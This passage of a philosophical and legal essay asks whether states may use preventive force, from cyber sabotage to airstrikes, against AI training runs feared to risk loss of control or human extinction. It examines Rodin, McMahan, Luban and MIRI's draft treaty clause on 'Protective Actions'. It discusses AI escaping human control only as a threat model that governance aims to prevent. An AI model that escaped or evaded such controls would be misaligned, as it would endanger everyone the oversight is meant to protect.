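Rodin illustrates this with a man who is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous husband. The man sees the husband looking through papers and knows that a letter among them will reveal the affair. He is almost certain that the husband will then try to murder him. It would still be wrong for him to kill the husband now, because the husband has only been looking through papers. Rodin draws the same lesson from the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for murders that infallible seers say they will commit. Better predictions would not justify using force against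 someone who has done nothing yet.

Rodin's other example leads to the opposite conclusion. Someone pulls a lever on a machine that will kill its victim in a year. If the victim will have no later chance to stop it, Rodin would let the victim act at once, provided the response is proportionate. The death is far off, but the attacker has already set it in motion. Cook presents Rodin as rejecting all pre-emptive force, but Rodin's position, at least in 2026, was less absolute.

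These examples help distinguish two catastrophes that defenders of strikes tend to treat as one. A state that fears domination is like the lover. Its rival may soon have the means to attack and be tempted to use them, but would still have to decide to attack, and Rodin expressly rules out force against a mere shift in power or a new capability. Loss of control is more like the machine, because once the developers have started the run, disaster could follow without any further decision by them. Walzer's emphasis on intent therefore makes force more plausible against a bid for domination, while Rodin's emphasis on what someone has already set in motion makes it more plausible against a possible accident.

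But unlike the man at the lever, who intends to kill and whose machine will do it, the developers intend no harm and may cause none. Rodin holds that the triggering act must itself be wrongful, and "can't just be something" that a person is fully entitled to do. His argument rules out a strike if developers are entitled to start the run, but it leaves open whether they are.

### Why good consequences are not enough

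Rodin's view implies that a person keeps his right to life even when his death would be useful. Otherwise Ana would be allowed to kill Ben's sleeping daughter whenever doing so would save two strangers. On this view, it still matters who has done wrong, even if a strike would save far more people than it killed.

In Byrne's account, Rodin also holds that nobody can accurately establish "the long-term balance of consequences" of a war. He applies this doubt to arguments on his own side. He told Gildea that permitting preventive war would probably make the world less stable, but that there is little good evidence and one can construct plausible arguments for the opposite conclusion. His case therefore does not depend on the High-level Panel's prediction about what would happen if every state claimed the right.

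The appeal to rights is hard to maintain when the stakes are high enough. Few people believe that one must respect a person's rights even if everybody on Earth will die as a result, and McMahan's wide limit already allows harm to innocent people as the lesser evil. Cook asks whether leaders can avoid thinking about consequences when they believe that immediate action would prevent a catastrophe. They probably cannot, and perhaps they should not. In that case, the argument against force depends mostly on Rodin's doubts about prediction. A leader would have to know that the strike made extinction less likely overall, after allowing for retaliation and for the projects that other countries would hide underground. It is hard to see how anyone could know this with much confidence.

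### Looking for the wrong in the preparation

Some defenders of preventive war argue that the wrongful act can come before the attack. Criminal law punishes people for conspiring to commit a crime before they commit it, and the legal philosopher David Luban uses this analogy to defend preventive war within limits. On this view, a state that declares hostile aims and gathers the means to achieve them has already done something wrong.

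Rodin replies with what he calls the conspiracy paradox. If intending and preparing a future attack is enough to justify force, then a state that publishes a doctrine of preventive war gives its enemies a justification for attacking it. MAIM would have the same problem, since each participant could treat the other's threats of sabotage as a conspiracy.

This is less of a paradox than it sounds, because a defender can say that only preparation for a *wrongful* attack counts, and that preparing to stop one is innocent. But the two sides then have to agree on who started it. Rodin observes that two suspicious states each arm out of fear of the other and see their own motives as defensive. In the 2007 chapter he adds that most modern states have standing armies that are always planning for war, so preparation is very weak evidence of which state is the aggressor. It would be even weaker evidence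 for AI, since a hostile project can look just like a commercial one.

### Whether imminence is only a proxy for necessity

The best reply to the strict view concerns the purpose of the imminence requirement. Suppose Ben locks Ana in his cellar on Friday and tells her he will burn the house down on Sunday. That night he falls asleep by the open door, and she can escape only by hitting him over the head. The fire is two days away, but almost everyone would let her do it, because she will not get another chance.

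Defenders of early force conclude that imminence is only a stand-in for necessity. In most cases the last chance to stop an attack comes just before it, so people lose nothing by following a rule that requires them to wait, and the rule prevents many mistakes. But when the last chance comes early, the same rule requires the victim to wait until defence is useless. Henry Shue, who edited *Preemption* with Rodin, accepts something close to this. According to Cook, Shue thinks early force may be the only option when it is the last chance to eliminate a certain and massive threat. If Yudkowsky is right that there may be no second attempt, stopping the training run might be such a chance.

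Defenders of the strict view reply that Ana's case involves more than necessity. Ben has already wronged her by locking her up and has announced that he will kill her. Imagine instead that he is asleep at home and has never threatened anyone, but an infallible seer tells Ana that he will decide on Sunday to burn down her house. She can stop him only by killing him tonight. Force is just as necessary as it was in the cellar, yet far fewer people would allow it, and the difference is that Ben has not yet done anything to her.

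In *Comment on Striking First*, McMahan gives a similar explanation of why Grotius and other classical writers opposed preventive defence. He compares such defence to punishing someone before he has committed a crime. The punishment might prevent a real crime, but the person has not yet made himself liable to it.

Rodin's argument seems right as far as it goes. Someone who proves that a training run is the last chance to act has shown that force is necessary, but must still identify a wrong. Rodin can therefore be flexible about timing without giving up his main point. Asked about nuclear weapons, he said that a state need not wait until the missile is in the sky and may act once the other side has begun the steps that lead to a launch.

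Rodin acknowledges that imminence is also useful as evidence. People can see troops massing at a border, whereas a government that strikes years ahead has to rely on forecasts. Shue's word "certain" is very demanding here, since nobody can be certain that a particular run will produce superintelligence, let alone that the system will escape. A government could also call every large run the last chance, even after earlier runs had finished without incident, and outsiders would have no way to check.

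The strict view is a weaker objection to sabotage than to bombing. Rodin starts from the right not to be killed, and an operation that corrupts a training run may kill nobody. A supporter of MAIM could therefore accept much of what Rodin says about killing and still defend its early stages. Byrne complains that *Preemption* never settles whether "military action" includes operations like Stuxnet, the computer worm that infected Iran's nuclear programme.

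The strict view remains uncomfortable when nobody intends the catastrophe. In Rodin's examples, a wrongful act eventually occurs, and the victim can respond to it. With AI, well-meaning developers might make a mistake that kills everyone, without anyone having attacked anyone else. A defender of the strict view could accept that result, but it is a lot to accept. The alternatives are to say that imposing such a risk is already a wrong, or that stakes this high can justify harming people who have done no wrong. Either would allow some preventive force.

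## Permitting preventive force under strict conditions

Some writers agree that a state could lose everything by waiting until an attack is imminent, but they do not want to let every frightened government go to war. They replace the imminence requirement with rules about how great the risk must be, which states may be attacked, or who must approve the attack and review it afterwards.

### How likely and how large

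In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel asked whether a country may go to war because a neighbour is becoming too powerful. He answered that power alone is not a threat, since the neighbour must also have the will to do harm. But he added that people can rarely be certain about the future and must act on probabilities, so the right to forestall a danger grows with both its probability and its size. A state should wait until it is sure if it faces only a small loss, but it may act much earlier if its survival is at stake. If a neighbour with a record of aggression is about to become formidable, other states may demand guarantees from it and use force if it refuses.

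In 2020, Jamal Nabulsi drew on Vattel to develop a model of just preventive war based on sufficient risk. Under this model, a state may act before an attack is imminent only if the threat is both likely and large enough. That rules out preventive war over a near-certain border skirmish, because the harm is too small, or over a devastating invasion that is very unlikely.

Human extinction is clearly a large enough harm, so the difficulty with AI is whether it is likely enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, says that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance of future AI advances causing extinction. But that figure covers all future AI development, and a missile hits only one data centre. If a hundred similar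 training runs shared the risk equally, each would have about a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. Each run would almost certainly kill nobody, but the expected number of deaths would still be eight million.

Whether a probability of one in a thousand is high enough depends on whether the threshold falls as the potential harm grows. Vattel thought a greater evil could make up for a lower probability. If we follow him all the way, the likelihood condition no longer sets a separate limit, and Nabulsi's model becomes the expected-harm calculation that alarmed critics. A fixed threshold of, say, one in ten preserves that limit, but it would forbid a state from using force to prevent a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. We could avoid both results by lowering the threshold for graver harms, but never below some floor, though any particular floor would be arbitrary.

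Like Walzer, Vattel also required signs of hostile will, and a careless developer shows none. Vattel's point about guarantees is more useful here, because a government that refuses to let inspectors into a data centre has turned down an easy way to reassure its neighbours. They can hold that refusal against the government even if it means no harm.

Vergara (2023), in *Rethinking Preemption And Prevention*, also replaces imminence, but with the far more demanding standard of certainty. A war is pre-emptive if an unjustified violation of rights is certain, however distant. On this view, a state that knew a rival would attack in five years could call its own strike pre-emptive, but a state that feared a one-in-ten chance of an accident next week could not.

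### A rule for every state

Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) asks what rule about force all states should live under. Its approach is rule consequentialism, which judges a rule by what happens when everyone follows it. Luban rejects Walzer's attempt to ground the ban on starting wars in rights. He thinks the ban is justified because it prevents wars, which is close to what the founders of the United Nations believed.

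A general permission for preventive war fails this test. Suppose two rivals are arming and the rule lets each strike first if it has good reason to fear the other. Each then has more to fear, because the other is also allowed to strike first, and so has a better case for striking. Their leaders would also be judging remote dangers on poor evidence and with a stake in the outcome. Luban concludes that wars would become too frequent and too routine. The race between the United States and China to build superintelligence fits this pattern closely.

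Luban allows an exception for serious threats from rogue states. He means militaristic states that hold an ideology favouring violence, have acted on it before and are building up the means to do so again. Few such states exist, so the exception would permit few wars, and outsiders can check a record of violence more easily than a prediction. Luban excludes threats to another country's hopes of a higher standard of living. He also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions, because otherwise the doctrine would justify too many wars.

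A government that fears a rival's AI will ruin its industries therefore has no case for using force. Loss of control is harder to classify, because the developers start the training run deliberately but do not choose the catastrophe. Such an accident might qualify if knowingly creating the danger is enough, but not if the developers must intend the harm.

Even on the generous reading, force would be permitted only if the builder were a rogue state. Other countries might then strike North Korea but not a peaceful democracy conducting an equally dangerous training run. This restriction makes sense if the fear is conquest, but it makes little sense if the fear is an accident, because we can learn almost nothing from a country's history of aggression about whether its engineers will lose control of an AI.

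Shue (2005), replying to Luban, read the article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy and asked whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous. This reading seems harsh, since the article rejects the general doctrine. But a government that wants a war will say that its enemy is a rogue state, and under Luban's rule no one has the job of checking that claim.

### Approval before a strike and review after it

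The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to fill this gap in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They start from the basic rights of all people, whatever their country, and ask what institutions would protect everyone both from unjustified attacks and from the harm that could come from doing nothing. They note that reducing one of these risks can increase the other. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then stopping it would do more harm.

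Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body investigate after the action. That body checks whether the state's earlier claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate. If the state struck on false grounds, it faces penalties. States that opposed the action must also answer for their claims, and they face penalties if the review goes against them.

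A powerful country might promise to pay compensation and then refuse, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put assets in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in 1981 when they settled the hostage crisis. The country might also use its veto to block the report on its own conduct. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck. The Security Council could agree before the strike to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, so that nine votes would be enough and no member would have a veto.

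If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. This is the weakest part of the scheme, especially for AI, because the coalition would exclude China, whose data centres are among the most likely targets. In later work, the two authors doubted such a coalition, partly because China and Russia might see it as an alliance against them.

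Banta (2018), a critic of what he calls "cosmopolitan preventive war", counts this scheme among the most sophisticated of its kind. But AI poses a particular problem for its after-the-fact review. Investigators can look for hidden weapons after a war fought over them, but examining chips and records after a strike on a training run cannot show what the finished model would have done. And if the Council wrongly forbids a strike and the worst happens, nobody will be left to impose the penalties. Review works much better when it only has to establish whether somebody broke a measurable limit, which a treaty can set.

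### What Article XII permits

Under the November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coalition led by the United States and China would supervise AI chips, ban large training runs and restrict some research. Article XII puts the predictable force that Yudkowsky has called for into legal terms, as "Protective Actions".

The article first declares superintelligence anywhere on Earth a threat to every member. It then cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". *Article XII*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same appeal in almost the same words. Article 51 requires an armed attack, and neither version claims that a training run is one.

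**Credible evidence.** A member may act on "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. Imminence now refers to the start of the forbidden work rather than to an attack. The draft does not define credible evidence, but Article II makes the aim of superintelligence much easier to prove by having members assume it for any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's training limits.

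The main limit on training is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it below the level they expect to be dangerous, to allow for better algorithms. A hobbyist would not reach it by accident, because sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly two years at full speed. But a government could become a target of force over a training run that hardly anyone expects to produce superintelligence.

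Force should be a **last resort**. Members should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since the article justifies early force by the speed of the threat, a government could describe almost any large training run as time-sensitive. But the treaty's procedures are fast. A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection. A member that bombed a data centre without using these procedures would need a very strong justification for skipping them.

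The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be "necessary and proportionate to prevent such activities", which, like Ago's test, judges force against its aim. Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is a weak promise because it does not clearly forbid strikes that cause excessive civilian harm. The drafters also chose not to require that data centres be built away from cities, since they expect that members could disable them without much collateral damage. They mention that another treaty might treat data centres as military facilities. That would help with the law of targeting but put anyone working inside in more danger.

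**No pretexts.** Members may not use Protective Actions to take territory or resources, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims. The article forbids permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation. Force must end when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over.

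**Public statement.** The attacker must publish its protective purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. It must also commit to stopping when those conditions are met. It may delay the statement for security reasons. It does not have to publish its evidence, though Buchanan and Keohane would require it to present that evidence before attacking, so that investigators could later compare its claims with the facts.

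Under the no-retaliation clause, members agree not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. This clause matters most for limiting the risk of escalation. It may also be the hardest to keep, because a government whose data centre has just been blown up would have to decide within hours whether the attack was measured, long before anyone had reviewed it.

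The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may order extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. The article does not provide compensation for a mistaken strike.

### How the draft fares under Nabulsi and Luban

The draft meets Nabulsi's condition on size because it defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that a catastrophe is likely enough once a run passes the limit, so nobody has to show how probable one is. This is normal in law. Police can enforce a speed limit without proving that a particular driver was about to kill someone, but the usual penalty for speeding is a fine rather than force. To satisfy Nabulsi, a member would need separate evidence that the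 run was dangerous enough to justify the force it planned to use, and the word "proportionate" may not be enough to make the member produce that evidence.

Luban's test suits the treaty better. A public limit that applies to the United States and China as much as to North Korea would permit far fewer wars than a rule about reasonable fear. It would also give rivals a way to avoid being attacked, and it does not depend on anyone's ideology. The main weakness is that any member may decide alone that the limit has been passed. With a large membership, a false alarm in one member state could start a war that the others would have stopped. Requiring prior approval except in genuine emergencies would bring the rule much closer to one every state could live under.

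The draft also departs from Luban's exception by permitting force against countries that are not rogue states. The likely defense is that an accident in a peaceful country would be just as deadly, which is true. But Luban's exception was narrow to limit mistakes and abuse, so a treaty that widens it has to control them in some other way.

### When the United States or China strikes

The treaty leaves that control to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they may remain its only members. The Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft does not specify whether a finding against an attacker counts as proactive, but the *Summary* describes the Council as governing by unanimous consensus, and no rule requires a member to step aside in its own case.

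If the United States bombs a Chinese data centre, it can veto any condemnation by the Council, and China can veto any finding that China broke the treaty, so the Council will probably find nothing. China will then say that the attack was not measured and that it has the right to retaliate, and the United States will deny both. If the two countries together bomb a third, they will review their own decision. The review can therefore restrain only the other members, which probably have less power to do harm.

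Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no treaty would work without both countries and that a small Council can act quickly. The UN Charter rests on a similar bargain. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who likened the Security Council's veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" that stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. But when a veto blocks the Security Council, force remains forbidden. Under the draft treaty, a member may strike first and face review later, so the strike goes uncondemned if the treaty's Council is blocked.

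Franck's procedural vote cannot solve this, because a majority in a Council of two requires both members. The two governments could instead let an outside panel judge the evidence and put compensation in escrow before either of them acts. Neither would like this arrangement, but it would protect each against the other's mistakes, and two countries willing to let foreign inspectors approve their training runs might accept it.

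### Consent and the states that never sign

The clearest difference between a treaty and unilateral force is consent. Suppose everyone on Ana's street agrees to store no more than 20 litres of petrol and to let any neighbour remove the excess. If Ben signed and keeps 200 litres, he can hardly complain of trespass when Ana drains his cans. Carla, who moved in later and refused to sign, can complain, because her neighbours cannot give one another permission to enter her garage. If Ana may break in, the danger must be what justifies it.

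The same holds in international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Yet Article XII of MIRI's treaty allows members to strike non-members, and Article I denies non-members any AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. MIRI describes the treaty in one place as acknowledging a right to carry out such strikes, and in another as authorising them. A treaty can authorise force against its own members, but against non-members it can only acknowledge a right that already exists. Rodin and other defenders of the strict view dispute that this right exists.

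Even when the target is an outsider, signing makes a strike less likely to start a great-power war or to serve one country's ambitions. Members have promised not to retaliate on the outsider's behalf, they may have better evidence than a single government, and at least some of them have given up the same activity themselves. Abecassis, one of the drafters, presents the coalition as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. But an alliance lets its members defend one another only when at least one of them has a right of self-defence, so the coalition would still have to show that a training run gives rise to that right.

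Consent has limits even among members. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the UN Charter, which bans preventive force without the Security Council's approval, takes priority over other treaties under Article 103. Members could answer that the ban does not cover force a state has agreed to, but lawyers disagree about how far a state can consent in advance. A government can waive its own complaint about an attack on its territory, but it is much less clear that it can waive the right to life of technicians the attack might kill.

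The consent also has to be free. The Vienna Convention voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force. The drafters hope to persuade most countries to join with security guarantees and access to AI, and with economic sanctions where necessary. However, a small country would know that it could be bombed for the same training run whether or not it joined, and that outside the treaty it would have no say and no AI chips. Its signature would therefore be much weaker evidence of agreement than China's.

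A member may withdraw from the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XV keeps it subject to Protective Actions even after it leaves. The drafters cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea was still a member of the United Nations and had accepted the Council's authority by joining. In their later work, Buchanan and Keohane proposed that fragile democracies sign contracts inviting other states to intervene if someone overthrew them by force, and they insisted that a legitimate government be able to revoke such a contract at will. The AI treaty's drafters cannot offer that, because a country could then revoke its consent on the day it started the forbidden run.

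Members could agree to something less violent. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials install kill switches in the large clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. Both countries would have agreed to the switches before any dispute, and using them need not kill anyone. As long as the switches worked, it would be very hard to argue that bombing a cluster was necessary.

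## Whether training a dangerous AI system is a wrong that others may resist by force

A coalition that bombs a data centre in a country outside its treaty cannot appeal to that country's consent, so it has to show that the training run wrongs the people it endangers. Developers may wrong people without attacking anyone, by exposing them to a risk the developers have no right to impose. Critics of strikes miss this possibility when they call the run peaceful computing, and so do some defenders of strikes when they call a bid for superintelligence aggression.

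### Threats, accidents and weapons

Suppose Ben clears the petrol out of his garage and builds a small nuclear reactor there.

If he tells Ana that on Sunday he will vent radioactive gas through her windows, he is *threatening* her. He means to use the reactor as a weapon to hurt her.

Or perhaps he only wants to sell cheap electricity, but he has skimped on the cooling system and the core might melt. He is *endangering her by accident*. He hopes the core won't melt, but it could without any further decision by him.

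In another version of the case, the reactor is sound, but Ben is quietly collecting the plutonium it makes. He is *acquiring the means to harm Ana*. She now has to trust him more than she did, but he has not threatened her and the reactor is not about to fail.

If Ben has announced that he will gas Ana, she may use serious force when nothing milder would stop him. If the reactor's cooling is faulty, most people would let her break the lock and shut the reactor down, and perhaps push Ben aside, but would hesitate to let her shoot him. If he is only collecting plutonium, she may demand an inspection and take precautions. Almost everyone owns something that could kill a neighbour, such as a car, and owning it wrongs nobody unless no private person should have it.

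A training run can fall under any of these headings, or several at once. A government that announced it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals would be threatening them. A company that rushes a run to beat its competitors may endanger everyone by accident, and a defence ministry that wants a quiet advantage is acquiring means. Calling a run "peaceful" excludes only the threat, since a peaceful run may still be unsafe. "Attack" doesn't fit the accidental case either, because the developers are not directing harm at anybody.

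### When imposing a risk wrongs someone

Everybody imposes some risk on others. When Ana drives to work, she might kill a pedestrian, but the chance is tiny, she takes care, and the pedestrian probably drives too. Ben's faulty reactor is different because the danger is large and avoidable, and he keeps the profits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial site may impose on any member of the public. A training run with a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction would expose every person on Earth to ten times that risk without asking them. If the estimate is anywhere near right, the people running it are doing something wrong even if nothing bad happens. However, an inspector who finds a factory above the limit orders it to close, and the wrong that justifies her order would not justify killing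 the managers.

Developers can reply that the risk is far smaller than critics think. If they reasonably believe this, they are not reckless, even if they are wrong. They can also reply that a less careful rival would otherwise build the system first, so their own run makes the world safer. That would be a good defence if it were true, but every company in a race can make the same claim, and they cannot all be more careful than their rivals.

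### McMahan on liability before an attack

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), McMahan holds that people become liable to force when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, or for wrongfully putting others at risk of one. He rejects the traditional view that the innocent are those who are "currently harmless", a definition he takes from Thomas Nagel's account of the tradition in *The Ethics of Killing in War*. On that view, preventive force always strikes the innocent, because its targets are not yet harming anyone.

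Two of McMahan's invented cases show how a person's responsibility for a danger affects whether using force against him wrongs him. In the Future Killer Case, doctors discover that a five-year-old boy has genes that make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. In the Paralysis Case, an illness is about to paralyse you temporarily, and an old enemy has written a plan in his diary to kill you in hospital. The police think you are deluded, and no other hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy now without wronging him, because he is responsible for the danger you are in. He thinks anyone who locks up the boy wrongs him, because the boy has done nothing, though he is at least as dangerous.

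A high probability of harm is therefore not enough to make somebody liable. Developers who could not have known that their system was dangerous would resemble the boy. Those who knew and went ahead would be in a worse position than the boy, but not in the same position as the enemy, because they do not want anyone to die.

An earlier offence can also help justify defensive force. McMahan imagines a violent, jealous husband who will hold his wife captive for two days, until the army ships him abroad, and who may well kill her before he leaves. Two days of captivity would not on its own justify killing him. But the captivity wrongs her, makes murder easier and is evidence that he may commit it, so she is justified in responding to the captivity and the danger together. If he had instead cheated on his taxes, that would not count, because it has nothing to do with the danger to her.

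A secret data centre that breaks a treaty looks more like the captivity than the tax fraud, because the breach brings the dangerous system closer and suggests that the centre's owners have something to hide. McMahan reasons similarly about Iraq in 2003. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, it would have been violating the 1991 ceasefire, and that might have made it liable to preventive action. But he requires the initial offence to be one that can itself justify defence. It is doubtful that exceeding a limit on computation is such an offence, particularly for a country that never agreed to the limit.

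McMahan's closest real example is Osirak, the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Iraq had never signed an armistice with Israel, and an official Baghdad newspaper had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have released radioactive material, so Israel believed it had to act at once or not at all. McMahan sees a very strong case that the raid was legitimate. He stresses that it killed nobody, although most accounts put the dead at ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. A training run may have a similar deadline, but a company building a commercial model has not said that the model is meant for use against an enemy.

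In all these examples of liability, someone intends to kill. Elsewhere, McMahan extends the idea to accidents. In his example, a conscientious driver's well-kept car suffers a freak fault and veers towards a pedestrian. He holds that the pedestrian may use lethal force against the driver, because the driver chose to operate a dangerous machine knowing it could go wrong. Many philosophers find this harsh. Executives who have publicly warned that their technology might end humanity have much less of an excuse than the driver.

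But the driver becomes liable only when the car is heading for someone, so nobody may shoot out his tyres while he is driving normally. During most training runs, the developers are like a driver whose car is still on the road. They can be liable at that stage only if the risk is so great that starting the run was already wrong. McMahan's account allows for this, and it supports the view that reckless developers may forfeit their chips and their freedom to continue, but it gives weaker support for killing them.

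### Executives, engineers, guards and residents

Even if the project is wrongful, a strike may kill people who are not responsible for it. The planners of an unjust war are usually out of reach, as McMahan observes, and the soldiers a preventive war would kill may never have heard of the plan. The problem is worse with a data centre, because the people who design a model can work a thousand miles from the chips.

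Executives bear the most responsibility because they know about the danger, decide whether to go ahead and could stop. They are also the least likely to be in a building that is attacked. McMahan opposes attacks on a country's political leaders because such attacks tend to backfire and weaken the useful convention against assassination, and much the same is true of attacks on company heads.

**Engineers** who build the automated research system contribute far more to the danger than staff who repair network cables, and some staff are there to make the model safer. McMahan finds it plausible that volunteer soldiers share responsibility for an unjust war their government later plans, because they enlisted knowing that they might have to fight. An engineer who joins a laboratory that openly aims at superintelligence has made a comparable choice. But the engineer's responsibility is partial,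 and McMahan suggests that liability varies with the degree of responsibility.

Guards resemble McMahan's conscripts, who know nothing about their government's plans and are liable only to a very low degree, if at all. A guard protects the building and may be armed, but probably knows no more about the model than the cleaners do.

**Nearby residents** are not liable at all. That includes people who benefit from the company's taxes, or who simply failed to protest.

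The law protects most of these people more strongly than McMahan's account does. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that data centre staff are civilians and may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It leaves open whether keeping a partly military data centre running could count as direct participation. Training a commercial model in peacetime plainly would not, so an executive might be morally liable to some harm even though the law forbids targeting him.

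### Harming people who are not liable

Defenders of a strike on a working data centre therefore need a justification for killing people who have done little or nothing wrong. They usually fall back on the claim that the killing is the lesser evil. McMahan concedes that it may be permissible to lock up the boy in the Future Killer Case for life, because of the people he would otherwise kill. The boy still has his right to freedom, but the need to protect others overrides it. The people who lock him up are treating him unjustly, so they owe him compensation and might have to go to great lengths to make his life normal and happy.

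Attacking someone who still has a right not to be attacked requires a much larger gain to justify it than attacking someone who has lost that right. If five murderers come for Ana, she may kill all five to save herself, because doing so wrongs none of them. But she may not kill Ben's sleeping daughter to save two people, because the girl still has her right to life and a small net gain in lives does not outweigh it. McMahan says that for a war to be justified in overriding rights, the consequences of not fighting would have to be "disastrous" when "considered impartially", so a government may not give its own citizens extra weight.

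Human extinction meets that standard. It would also kill the guards and residents whom a strike would endanger, which is unlike most cases in war. Suppose that a run has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and that a strike would remove the danger but kill 500 of the five million people in a nearby city, with no way of knowing which 500. Each resident would face a one in 10,000 chance of death from the strike instead of one in 1,000 from the run, so a well-informed resident might prefer the strike. The same reasoning would not apply to the guard on duty, who would almost certainly die in it. The comparison also depends on the developers being unable to start again in another building.

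A state that fell back on the lesser-evil justification would owe compensation to the families of the dead even if the strike was right. MIRI's draft treaty offers no compensation, even for a mistake. People who are not liable to attack also normally keep their right to defend themselves, so a guard may shoot at the incoming drones, and his country may well be entitled to help him. The attacking state could therefore have no grounds to complain when the other side fought back, even if its attack was justified.

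### The legal duty to prevent harm abroad

In 2001, the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, separate from the articles on state responsibility it finished that year. They cover activities that are lawful in themselves but might cause significant physical harm in another country, and they expressly include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It should require prior authorisation, have the danger assessed, and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed.

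A dangerous training run fits this description quite well. The International Court of Justice treats the basic duty of prevention as binding custom, although the articles themselves are not a treaty. The duty is to take care, so a government that did everything reasonable would not have broken it even if disaster followed. Neighbouring states also have no veto, and if the consultations fail, the state may let the activity go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account.

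In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are already obliged to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life, which in human rights law requires governments to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. They cite the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which has held that a state's duty of care applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete. In a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the same tribunal found that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information and work out how to deal with the risks.

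The argument is weakest where it moves from environmental law to AI. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars apply the precautionary principle only to the environment, and that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative international decision recognising it as a general principle. The duty to prevent transboundary harm supports a similar conclusion more securely, because it covers unlikely disasters without relying on the precautionary principle.

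If a government breaches its duty by letting a company start a dangerous training run with no safety checks, other states can demand that it stop the run and repair any damage, sue if a court has jurisdiction, and take countermeasures such as suspending trade commitments. But under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, countermeasures cannot include force. Nor can other states claim self-defence, because that requires an armed attack and failing to supervise a company is not one.

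The International Court of Justice made this distinction in the Corfu Channel case in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. But the Court also found that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without its permission three weeks after the explosions. Albania's wrong did not entitle Britain to use force, even if only to remove mines that were a real danger.

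A plea of necessity comes closer to what defenders of strikes want. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, but it cannot excuse aggression. The Commission's commentary mentions the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and no country protested, so other states have accepted the bombing of a hazard that was attacking nobody. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck outside any state's territory and was already leaking, while a data centre is a staffed building on another country's soil.

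### The attacks on data centres in 2026

States bombed several data centres in 2026 for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Euronews (2026), debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had acted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities.

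Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, finds that reason unacceptable as it stands, because an attacker must establish what a building is used for before bombing it. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The contribution must be "actual and discernible", and an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The American military does buy cloud services from Amazon, but there was no public evidence that any armed force was using these sites.

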